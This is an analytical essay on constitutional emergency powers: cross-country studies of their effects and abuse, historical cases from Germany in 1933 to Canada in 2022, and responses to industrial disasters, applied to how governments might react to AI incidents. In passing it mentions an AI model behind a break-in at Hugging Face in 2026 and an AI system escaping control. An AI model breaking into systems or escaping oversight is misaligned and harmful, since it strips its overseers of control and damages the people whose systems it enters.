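The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt study what they call the "emergency constitution", the parts of a constitution that set rules for emergencies before anyone declares one. Their paper *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024) reports that about 90% of countries now have such provisions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014. Only seventeen countries have discarded these provisions, and all of them except Austria later brought them back.

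To compare constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt built an Index of Emergency Powers. It has six parts, each with a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score is better for the executive:

- who can declare an emergency
- who has to approve the declaration
- what grounds justify it
- whether the executive can dissolve parliament
- whether it can suspend basic rights
- whether it can take private property and censor the media

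The overall score is the average of the scores on six parts. For example, a constitution might let a president declare an emergency alone, without approval and on almost any grounds, and then suspend rights, seize property and censor newspapers, but not dissolve parliament. If it scored 1 on five parts and 0 on the other, its overall score would be 5/6, or about 0.83. Separate averages of the first three and last three scores measure how easy an emergency is to declare and how much power the executive gets from it, respectively.

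The trends since 1950 are mixed. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* finds that the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. The share that require somebody else's approval also rose, from 44% to 56%. More constitutions now limit how long an emergency can last and require legislative approval to extend it, but only about 36% did so in 2017.

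Constitutions also differ in the grounds they accept for declaring an emergency. In 2017, 49% of emergency constitutions named war or aggression, 39% internal security, 38% a national disaster and 26% a "general danger". Technological failure is not listed separately, so a government would have to fit an AI incident under one of these categories. It could fit nearly anything under "general danger", but citing "internal security" would imply that the country faced an enemy.

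The index leaves out powers that come from ordinary statutes, so a country can score low on it and still have a president with large emergency powers. This matters for AI because the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, sets out its main procedure for national emergencies in a statute, the National Emergencies Act.

### Do strong powers save lives?

If emergency powers help a government act quickly, they should save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this with natural disasters, which have a great advantage for research: a leader's ambitions can't cause an earthquake. Their data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and they include only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. In simplified form, they estimated the equation

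ln(killed) = α + β ln(affected) + γ(index score) + controls + error

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. The number of people affected stands for the size of the disaster. If generous powers save lives, γ should be negative, since a higher score would mean fewer deaths in a disaster of the same size. The controls include income, population, region and type of government.

The study found that the more power a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die. The power to suspend basic rights accounts for most of this result. How easy it is to declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths. In severe disasters, governments with broader emergency powers also violated physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, more heavily.

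Bjørnskov and Voigt's explanation, that governments use disasters as a pretext, may be right, but it is less certain because they found no detectable difference in deaths according to whether the government had declared an emergency. If officials caused deaths by misusing emergency powers, the effect should be strongest when those powers were in force. The estimates for declarations are imprecise, though, so the study could have missed a real difference. It's also possible that generous emergency provisions are common in countries that are badly run in ways the controls don't capture, since politicians write constitutions, even though politics doesn't affect when earthquakes strike.

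At the very least, the study found no sign that broad powers save lives in disasters, so someone who defends suspending rights in an AI emergency can't assume that doing so would help. The case for a power to shut down a particular AI system is different because that power acts on the source of the harm, which no power can do in an earthquake.

### When governments break their own rules

Constitutional limits on emergency powers don't always work. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) covers 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, ignored the constitution's rules during it or prolonged it beyond the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters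 did.

Bjørnskov and colleagues also examined 97 emergencies that followed domestic events and found more unlawful behaviour in countries with two legislative chambers than in those with one. This is surprising, because a second chamber should be an additional check. Perhaps leaders who expect it to refuse don't ask for its approval. Emergencies were also more often unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring them. This is probably a reason for legislators to be cautious about adding AI incidents to such a list, although 97 cases is a small sample.

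*Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) cites earlier research indicating that emergency provisions in constitutions restrain democratic governments after terrorist attacks. Having such provisions may therefore be better than having none, even if those that grant broad powers are worse than strict ones.

*The abuse of emergency provisions*, by Patrick Peltz of the University of Hamburg, covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Peltz found that democracy tended to decline after emergencies over domestic man-made events, but not after natural disasters. Abuse was less likely where the country had an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government, and it also depended on the design of the emergency provisions.

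Peltz's result for natural disasters is evidence against the idea that emergency powers corrupt any government that holds them. It also fits the selection problem, because a leader can provoke or exaggerate unrest much more easily than a flood. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that rights suffer in severe natural disasters. This does not necessarily contradict Peltz's result, because their sample includes autocracies and poorly established democracies, and a government can mistreat people after a hurricane without a lasting decline in democracy.

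An AI failure is man-made, which on Peltz's evidence puts it in the more dangerous group of emergencies. But that group presumably includes riots and coup attempts, in which a government can name an enemy among its own citizens. Misuse of AI by a domestic political group would also give the government such an enemy, but an AI malfunction at a power company would not. A government that wanted more power would therefore have a motive to describe an ambiguous incident as misuse.

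Bryan Rooney's research suggests that strong emergency powers can also affect whether a crisis happens at all. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, introduced the Democratic Emergency Powers dataset, which codes the formal rules for emergencies in all democracies from 1800 to 2012. For a related dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney examined 147 constitutions, more than 500 amendments and many statutes. Rooney argues in the dissertation that emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite crises, because a crisis gives them access to those powers. In the data, democracies with stronger emergency powers were more likely to enter international conflicts. Leaders can't easily arrange for an AI system to escape, but they can much more easily decide how much to publicize an escape and how long to call it an emergency.

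### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusual number of emergencies with the same cause. In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency at the same time. Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, used reports collected that April to judge which countries were at risk of democratic decline:

| Judgement in April 2020 | Number of countries |
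|---|---|
| High risk | 48 |
| Medium risk | 34 |
| Low risk | 47 |
| Closed autocracy, with little left to lose | 25 |

They checked each government's response for nine kinds of violation, including discriminatory measures, restrictions on the media, and new executive powers with no end date or oversight. A country's worst score decided its rating, so one severe violation was enough for "high risk". The researchers then raised a country's risk rating by one level if its democracy had declined substantially over the previous ten years. That applied to 26 countries, including the United States and Poland.

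The figure of 48 high-risk countries counts warnings, not observed declines. Checking those warnings against later democracy scores is difficult because the index gives extra weight to countries already in decline. It would look accurate even if the pandemic had changed nothing and those countries had continued on their earlier course. Measuring recovery requires still later scores, from after the pandemic measures ended, and, as with Higgs's ratchet, a comparison with the course each country was already on.

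The researchers placed 47 countries in the low-risk group, judging that their governments had responded to a deadly worldwide emergency without endangering democratic standards. Lührmann and colleagues name Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies that had also done well at limiting deaths. So a frightening, fast-moving threat doesn't push every government into an authoritarian response, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kemp's stomp reflex.

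V-Dem researchers continued to track violations of democratic standards during the pandemic. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between these violations and reported deaths from COVID-19. A government that censors journalists can also hide deaths, which would make repressive governments look more successful than they were. Even so, they showed no advantage in the reported figures.

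### Power grabs without a declaration

Almost all of this research depends on formal declarations or formal rules, but a leader may not need either. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Leaders there used declared emergencies, but they also used other powers that had the same effect and talk of urgency that made unusual measures seem necessary. In 2000, for example, Venezuela's legislature passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez legislate by decree, and he issued 49 decrees under it. India's government relied on presidential orders so heavily that the paper calls it undeclared rule by decree.

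The institute chose five democracies that had all declined, so its study can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. But the study offers a reason why Lührmann and Rooney's estimate might be too low. If a leader dismantles democracy through undeclared emergency rule, their method counts the decline as happening without an emergency, which narrows the gap between the two groups. The selection problem pushes the estimate up, and nobody knows which error is larger.

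New data will help with some of these gaps. *Defining martial law* (2026) introduces a dataset on martial law, which governments use widely but researchers still understand poorly. But no dataset can yet include emergencies caused by AI, and the existing cases differ from an AI failure in ways that could matter. During a flood or an insurgency, the state usually has its own soldiers, engineers and police on the scene. After an AI failure, it may have to work through the company that built the system, and much of its new power might be the power to make demands of that company. If a government cited urgency to make AI companies hand over their users' records, but never declared an emergency, most of these datasets would not record one.

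## Historical cases of emergency powers after attacks and unrest

Statistical studies can't easily separate the effect of emergency powers from the intentions of the leaders who use them. Individual cases help, because archives, inquiries and court files often show what a government wanted before the crisis and who had a chance to stop it.

| Case | Trigger | Whom the government blamed | Main powers | Who could have refused | How the powers ended |
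|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Arson at the parliament building | Communists | Arrest without charge, censorship, control of state governments | Cabinet, president | With the Nazi regime in 1945 |
| India, 1975–77 | Court ruling against the prime minister, mass protests | Opposition parties | Detention without trial, censorship, decrees | Cabinet, president, parliament | The prime minister called an election and lost |
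| Turkey, 2016–18 | Attempted military coup | The Gülen movement | Decrees, mass dismissals, closures | Parliament, Constitutional Court | The emergency lapsed, but a new constitution gave the president lasting decree powers |
| Hungary, 2020–26 | Pandemic, then a war next door | No domestic culprit | Decrees that override statutes | Parliament, Constitutional Court | A new government ended them after an election |
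| United States, from 2001 | Attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people | Al-Qaeda and its supporters | Surveillance, detention, military force | Congress, courts | Piecemeal, and some remain |
| France, 2015–17 | Attacks that killed 130 people | Islamic State | House arrest and searches without a judge's approval | Parliament, courts | Parliament moved milder versions into ordinary law |
| Canada, 1970–71 | Two kidnappings | Quebec separatists | Arrest without warrant, a ban on one organisation | Cabinet, parliament | A temporary law expired |
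| Canada, 2022 | Blockades by truckers | Protesters and their funders | Bans on assemblies, frozen bank accounts | Cabinet, parliament | The government revoked them after nine days |

### Four badly damaged democracies

On 27 February 1933 Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch militant, set fire to the Reichstag, the German parliament building. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree* recounts that Hitler's government falsely portrayed the fire as part of a Communist plot. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". The decree allowed police to jail opponents without charge and the national government to take over the states. Another history, also titled *Reichstag Fire Decree*, reports that Vice Chancellor Franz von Papen objected in cabinet to the clause about the states, but the cabinet approved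 the decree.

On 4 February 1933, before the Reichstag fire, Hitler's cabinet restricted the press and allowed the police to ban political meetings. The fire let him go much further within a day, before anyone could properly investigate the arson. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the public did not know for five days whose AI model was responsible, which would have been plenty of time for a government that wanted to blame somebody else.

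Thousands of Communists and Social Democrats were soon in jail, while the Nazis campaigned unhindered. Even so, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote on 5 March and needed a coalition partner. Later that month, with armed Nazis in the hall and Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it.

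India's Emergency began with a threat to the prime minister's career. On 12 June 1975, a court voided Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for campaign violations, and opposition leaders demanded that she resign. On 25 June, the president signed a proclamation of emergency at her request. According to South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*, the Shah Commission, which the next government set up, found that Gandhi had made the decision alone, without consulting her cabinet, and that nothing justified the decision.

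In July 1977, a minister told India's Parliament that police had arrested some important leaders even before the government issued formal instructions on 26 June 1975, during the Emergency (Parliament of India, 1977). In other messages, the government told state governments to consider detaining active members of a named opposition party and to consult the information minister before arresting editors. In an earlier answer to Parliament, the home minister said 34,630 people had been held under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act. Republic World (2023) gives a broader count of about 111,000 arrests and detentions over the 21 months of the Emergency.

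The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, also gives the lower figure, "nearly 35,000". This agrees with the figure from 1977, even though today's ruling party descends from the party named in those messages and so has a reason to stress Gandhi's abuses.

The institutions that could have stopped Gandhi mostly went along. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not ask the courts to free them, and parliament amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations. The Emergency ended because Gandhi called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The new parliament then made a repeat harder. Since 1978, an emergency has required war, external aggression or armed rebellion, rather than just "internal disturbance", and the cabinet must give its advice in writing.

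Turkey's emergency had a much better justification. On 15 July 2016 a group of officers bombed parliament and tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any role. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, accepted that Turkey had faced a dangerous armed conspiracy. According to the Council of Europe's *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency* (2016), the Commission concluded that the government had good reasons to declare an emergency but took measures that went beyond what the Turkish constitution and international law allowed.

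The Venice Commission's *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) describes how Turkey's purge worked. The government could make laws by decree, and some decrees dismissed everyone on an attached list. The government argued that these lists counted as legislation, so the people on them could not appeal to any court. Officials dismissed other public servants through ordinary administrative decisions, which were open to appeal, and the commission could find no reason why a person was in one group rather than the other. More than 100,000 people had lost their jobs by December 2016. Good Authority later put the total above 140,000, with more than 40,000 people in jail.

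Parliament exercised no control over the individual decrees until October. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1991 that it could review emergency decrees that reached beyond the emergency, but it abandoned that position on 13 October 2016. It had already dismissed two of its own judges under the first decree, which made it awkward for the court to question that decree's validity.

Erdoğan's government had also targeted the Gülen movement long before the coup attempt. When members of the governing party faced corruption accusations in December 2013, the government called them a Gülenist plot and began closing institutions linked to the movement, including a bank and a newspaper. The emergency made such closures much easier. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017) cites official figures of 190 closed media outlets. In April 2017, with the emergency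 still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that moved most executive power to the president.

Hungary's government took similar powers in response to a disease rather than an attack. In March 2020 parliament passed *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus*, which let the government suspend statutes by decree for as long as the "state of danger" lasted. The act also halted by-elections and referendums. Gorondi reported in *Hungary approves extra government powers with no end date* that the bill passed 137 to 53, with four more votes than it needed. Parliament could withdraw its permission at any time, but as ConstitutionNet's *Hungary's Enabling Act* pointed out, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats.

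The government ended this emergency after three months. Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020) explains that a law with more than 400 articles restored the political rights the March act had suspended, but also copied the open-ended decree power into the disaster management statute, where the government could use it in the next state of danger. The law also widened the government's powers in a "state of medical crisis". That status lasts six months, the government can extend it indefinitely, and decrees issued under it don't need parliament's approval.

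Hungary declared a second state of danger in November 2020. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) examined all 1,081 emergency decrees from March 2020 to the end of 2024 and found more than a hundred with no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. The co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, gave the example of the government lifting confidentiality rules on tax information before the 2022 election so that the prime minister could send out letters (Telex, *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025).

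Orbán nevertheless lost the April 2026 election, which was held under the emergency. His successor, Péter Magyar, announced the end of rule by decree on 14 May (Erkul Dayanc, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*, 2026). According to Kurir's *Mađar ukinuo vanredno stanje koje je uvela Orbanova vlada*, the new law kept some emergency rules as ordinary law, including certain wider police powers. In September, Magyar's government also extended a separate emergency over migration, which dates from 2016. Nothing could justify its continued use, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). This is better evidence for a ratchet than Orbán's own extensions, because Magyar kept some of Orbán's powers even after defeating him.

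### Survival with lasting powers

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress authorised military force against those responsible, with only one member voting no. The authorisation had no end date, and later presidents relied on it to fight groups that did not exist in 2001. In October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance, and only one senator voted against it. Some of its wiretapping provisions resembled proposals the Clinton administration made after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, which Congress rejected at the time.

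The Patriot Act is a good test of sunset clauses, which end a law or power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new expiry dates. Those two lapsed in 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. One of them had been the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. That programme stayed secret until 2013, and Congress later ended it. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but for years most members did not know how the government was using the power they were renewing.

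American elections continued throughout, and the opposition won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. The courts also regained some authority. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention before a judge, but some had already been held there for more than six years.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, within hours of the first attacks in and around Paris. It used a 1955 law, passed during the war in Algeria, that let officials search homes and confine people to a town or a house without asking a judge first. A week later the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency for three months, and parliament later extended it five more times.

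The police carried out more than 4,000 searches. The government also put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the UN climate conference in Paris, although nobody suspected them of terrorism. It argued that the police, already stretched by the threat of another attack, could not also handle violent demonstrations, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this argument. In the activists' case, a government with no apparent plan to dismantle democracy used an emergency power against people unconnected to the threat that had justified it.

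France's Constitutional Council struck down the power to copy data from computers during searches, and President François Hollande abandoned a plan to write the state of emergency into the constitution. The emergency ended in November 2017, just after a new statute moved adapted versions of its main powers into ordinary law, with more involvement by judges. Those powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

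France and Hungary both fit Higgs's ratchet fairly well, because some of the emergency powers ended and some remained, but neither case fits the fear that such powers lead to dictatorship. Counting only lasting powers would put the two countries in the same group, even though Hungary's government used emergency decrees to rewrite hundreds of laws and no French government did.

### Canada's slower correction

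In October 1970 the Front de libération du Québec, a violent separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, Pierre Laporte. Canada's federal cabinet invoked the War Measures Act, a 1914 law that let it act against an "apprehended insurrection", meaning one it feared. The kidnappers killed Laporte the next day. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants, and most were never charged. In December parliament replaced the emergency regulations with a narrower temporary law, which expired on 30 April 1971.

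This emergency lasted about half a year, but the War Measures Act remained available until the Emergencies Act replaced it in 1988. The newer law defines a national emergency as an urgent, temporary and critical situation that seriously endangers Canadians, exceeds what a province can handle and "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada", according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). The law also covers serious threats to the country's sovereignty or security. Parliament must vote on a declaration, which expires after 30 days if it concerns public disorder, and the government must hold an inquiry afterwards.

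Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, against truckers and others who had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks and blocked border crossings in protest at COVID-19 rules. It banned some assemblies and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts, which the banks did without a court order. The government revoked the emergency declaration nine days later.

Canada's mandatory inquiry into the 2022 use of the Emergencies Act concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. But in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld an earlier ruling that the declaration was unreasonable, exceeded the government's authority and infringed the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) reports that the court gave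 weight to the law's narrow wording, which parliament had chosen because of past abuses under the War Measures Act. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* notes that the authorities had cleared protests elsewhere with ordinary powers, which made the Ottawa protest a local problem.

The Supreme Court could still reverse that decision, having agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to Droit-inc's *La Cour suprême se penchera sur la Loi sur les mesures d'urgence* (2026). Even if the government loses again, the first court ruling came almost two years after the nine-day emergency, too late to help the account holders at the time. The ruling's value is for the next emergency, when ministers will know that judges may check whether ordinary law would have been enough.

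### The Iraq War and plans waiting for a crisis

A crisis can also change policy without any new emergency power, by giving influence to a faction that already has a plan, which may have little to do with the crisis. From the late 1990s, American conservatives around a think tank, the Project for the New American Century, argued for removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. They did not get their way at first. George W. Bush criticised nation-building in the 2000 campaign, and his officials disagreed about foreign policy.

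The September 11 attacks allowed supporters of an invasion of Iraq to argue that the United States could not wait for a hostile state to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudis, and investigators found no Iraqi role in the attacks. Congress authorised the war in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. Inspectors never found the weapons stockpiles that the administration had described.

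Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts that people with a ready proposal will benefit from a crisis. The Iraq War suggests that the proposal only needs to match the general mood, in this case a sense that the world was dangerous and America should use its strength.

In online debates, some people who work on AI risk argue that an AI catastrophe on the scale of September 11 could lead to extreme policies that don't directly address what happened. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, people who worry about AI systems seizing control might benefit most. Officials might focus on the threat of something much worse, as Vice President Dick Cheney did when he worried about smallpox after 2001. Being right about the danger wouldn't guarantee good policy, since the occupation of Iraq went badly even by its supporters' standards.

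Participants in the same debates raised several objections:

- **Public anger.** The argument holds that elites led and the public followed. Americans who remember the period describe a widespread wish for revenge, and a feeling that one had to trust the president. Officials might have had less freedom without it.
- **Other motives.** Oil may have mattered more than any faction. The United States had also intervened in Cuba, Grenada and Panama without a shock like September 11, so perhaps the Iraq War needs no special explanation.
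- **Limits on the choice of target.** Saudi Arabia had closer links to the hijackers, but nobody had a plan to invade it, because a war there would have threatened America's oil supply. A faction's plan still has to be compatible with powerful interests.
- **The absence of a villain.** Opponents of the war had to answer the charge that they sympathised with a dictator. An AI accident might feel more like a train crash or a collapsed bridge, where people blame carelessness and nobody goes to war.

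Other motives explain why an invasion was attractive, but not why it came in 2003, since its supporters had wanted it for years. The comparison with accidents is a stronger objection. It applies well to an AI malfunction but much less well to misuse, where a terrorist or a foreign government could be responsible.

The faction with a ready plan need not be authoritarian, but *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is planning how to respond to an AI warning shot, especially an ambiguous one. If that is right, whoever already has a plan will have the advantage, and security agencies usually have a list of powers they want.

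### What separated the outcomes

A leader's earlier intentions seem to matter most. Hitler and Erdoğan were already acting against the people they later blamed. Mészáros's *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* dates the abuse of emergency powers to 2015, five years before the pandemic. India fits this pattern less well, since Gandhi's main aim was apparently to stay in office. Huq and Ginsburg's *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* similarly argues that the US constitution offers only weak protection against gradual erosion of democracy, so the outcome depends heavily on particular leaders and on popular resistance. But signs of bad intentions are easy to find once a leader has become a dictator, and many politicians want more power and never get it.

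President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to seize the buildings of parliament and the election commission, but the attempt failed. The Israel Democracy Institute credits large and rapid public protests, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation in the security forces with stopping him. The opposition also held a majority in parliament, and members who got into the building voted within hours to end martial law.

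The size of the vote for emergency powers is a poor guide to whether a legislature will later restrain the government. The French and American legislatures backed their governments by larger margins than Hungary's did, but their members could turn against the government later, and sometimes did. Orbán's majority owed its position to him and renewed his powers every time he asked.

In Germany, India and Turkey, the supposed enemy included people who could compete with the government for power or expose its misconduct, so jailing them directly helped the leader. The United States and France were fighting groups that had no chance of winning an election. Hungary is a worrying exception because it shows that a determined government can expand its power without a human enemy. A leader like Orbán could therefore use an AI malfunction for the same purpose.

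End dates did not reliably end emergency powers, because a legislature loyal to the government could keep extending them. Turkey's parliament extended its state of emergency seven times, for three months each time, and Hungary's extensions usually had end dates too. End dates did give independent legislatures an easy way to end a power. Canada's temporary law of 1970 expired on time, and two Patriot Act provisions eventually lapsed.

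These lessons all come from a biased sample. Four of the eight emergencies in the table ended with a broken or badly damaged democracy, a far higher rate than the cross-country data suggest. People remember the Reichstag fire because of what followed it, but most of the 853 emergency declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues collected are little known outside the countries concerned.

The table also leaves out attacks after which the government declared no emergency. In July 2011 a far-right terrorist killed 77 people in Norway, and the prime minister responded by promising more openness and democracy. In March 2004 bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. The Spanish government blamed Basque separatists, although evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants. The election went ahead on schedule, and the governing party lost.

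## What governments did after technological disasters

People could see an AI failure as a deliberate attack or as an industrial accident caused by carelessness. After an attack, governments look for enemies and give new powers mostly to police, soldiers and intelligence services. When they respond to an accident, they look for causes, and the new powers mostly go to regulators, who use them on companies. Patrick Peltz's finding that democracy tends to decline after man-made emergencies may therefore not hold for industrial accidents.

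| Disaster | Deaths | Main inquiry | What changed | Effect on liberties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | None | Presidential commission | Stricter rules, inspectors at every plant | Almost none |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Thousands | Government scientists, then courts | Environmental law in India, disclosure law in the United States | Victims lost the right to sue for themselves |
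| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 within months; estimates of later deaths start at about 4,000 | Closed government commission | Two international treaties | Secrecy, then more openness |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | One from radiation, by the government's count; over 2,000 from the evacuation and its aftermath | Independent parliamentary commission | New regulator | Closed zones, disputes over access to information |

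### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments showed it as closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and they cut back its emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. About two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of roughly 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal regulator.)

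No single event has had a greater impact on nuclear regulation than the Three Mile Island accident, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Nearly all of the changes that followed fell on companies. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, staffed an operations centre around the clock and made plants report significant events immediately. The industry also set up its own body to police safety.

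The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively, and recommended restructuring it. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. This fits the theory of focusing events, since the accident made old problems politically important.

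The gains in oversight were not permanent. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the accident with opening the nuclear industry to public scrutiny, but says a Republican Congress targeted the resulting safety culture in the 1990s. If that is right, the government lost powers that even critics of government abuse would want it to keep.

Writers who apply this history to AI often worry about harm to the industry rather than to liberty. Just Security (2025) warned that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of those accidents, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders years before Three Mile Island in 1979.

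### An emergency power that stretched

The Three Mile Island accident led to a concentration of power inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency had five commissioners with equal authority, and President Jimmy Carter told Congress that such a group could not handle an emergency quickly or speak with one voice. His reorganisation plan, reproduced in the U.S. Code (1980), let the chairman act alone in an emergency at a facility the NRC regulated. The chairman had to follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allowed, and give them a full report afterwards.

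In 2011 the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, used this power in response to the accident at Fukushima, a Japanese plant that the NRC did not regulate. He was vague about which of his actions relied on it. In a letter that the NRC released, he argued that much of the work was communication and monitoring, which a chairman may do in normal times. The dispute became partisan. The Office of Ed Markey (2011), a Democratic congressman for whom Jaczko had once worked, defended him and accused the other four commissioners of trying to delay safety reforms. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2011) accused Jaczko of undermining his colleagues and staff.

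World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* reports that the NRC's inspector general found Jaczko had not acted improperly. The power was meant for American facilities, but the NRC had also used it during the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the inspector general accepted that as a precedent. Jaczko did not have to announce that he was using it. The U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* now requires a chairman who uses the power to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day, and to explain why.

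Officials stretched a narrow power with sensible safeguards to cover first a terrorist attack and then a foreign accident. No citizen lost any freedom, and the correction was easy. But an official with the power to switch off AI models could stretch it in the same way, and would have more reason to than an official with power over reactor valves, because newspapers and political campaigns rely on AI models.

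### Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed more people than the September 11 attacks. India declared no emergency over Bhopal, and its constitution had not allowed one for a gas leak since 1978. Parliament instead passed a law in 1986 that lets the central government close a dangerous factory or cut off its water and electricity. That same year the US Congress, prompted by Bhopal and a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, required companies to tell the public which hazardous chemicals they store and release.

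India restricted the victims' right to sue. A 1985 law made the government their only representative in court, on the grounds that poor and sick people could not take on a multinational company alone. That argument was fair, but state-owned institutions held shares in the company's Indian subsidiary. In 1989 the government settled for $470 million, about a seventh of its original demand, without consulting the victims. After an AI failure, a government could similarly take over everyone's claims against a developer and settle them cheaply, especially if its ministries depended on that developer's models.

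Chernobyl is useful evidence about whether concentrated power keeps people safe, but it can't show whether accidents damage democracies, because the Soviet Union was not one. Soviet officials knew that inserting the control rods to shut down this type of reactor could briefly raise its power, but they did not tell the operators. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, officials took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. They told the world only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Children in the affected areas went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer, though few died of it.

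Posner and Vermeule assume that restricting liberty generally increases security. At Chernobyl, a free press would probably have given people more of both. Secrecy also weakened the Soviet state. Mikhail Gorbachev used the disaster to argue for more openness, and environmental protest became one of the first tolerated forms of opposition in several Soviet republics.

Japan declared a nuclear emergency on 11 March 2011, hours after a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the government later made it an offence to enter the area within 20 kilometres of the plant without permission. It based these severe restrictions on the hazard rather than on anyone's politics. The declaration was still in force more than a decade later, but Japan continued to hold free elections, and in December 2012 voters removed the party that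 had declared the emergency. The cross-national statistics suggest that a long emergency is a warning sign, but Japan's experience shows that it does not prove abuse.

Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator, the regulators and the government. A new regulator replaced the old one, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the operator avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and it emerged in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use it. Journalists feared that officials would use a 2013 state secrets law to hide nuclear information, although the government justified the law mainly by the need to share intelligence with allies.

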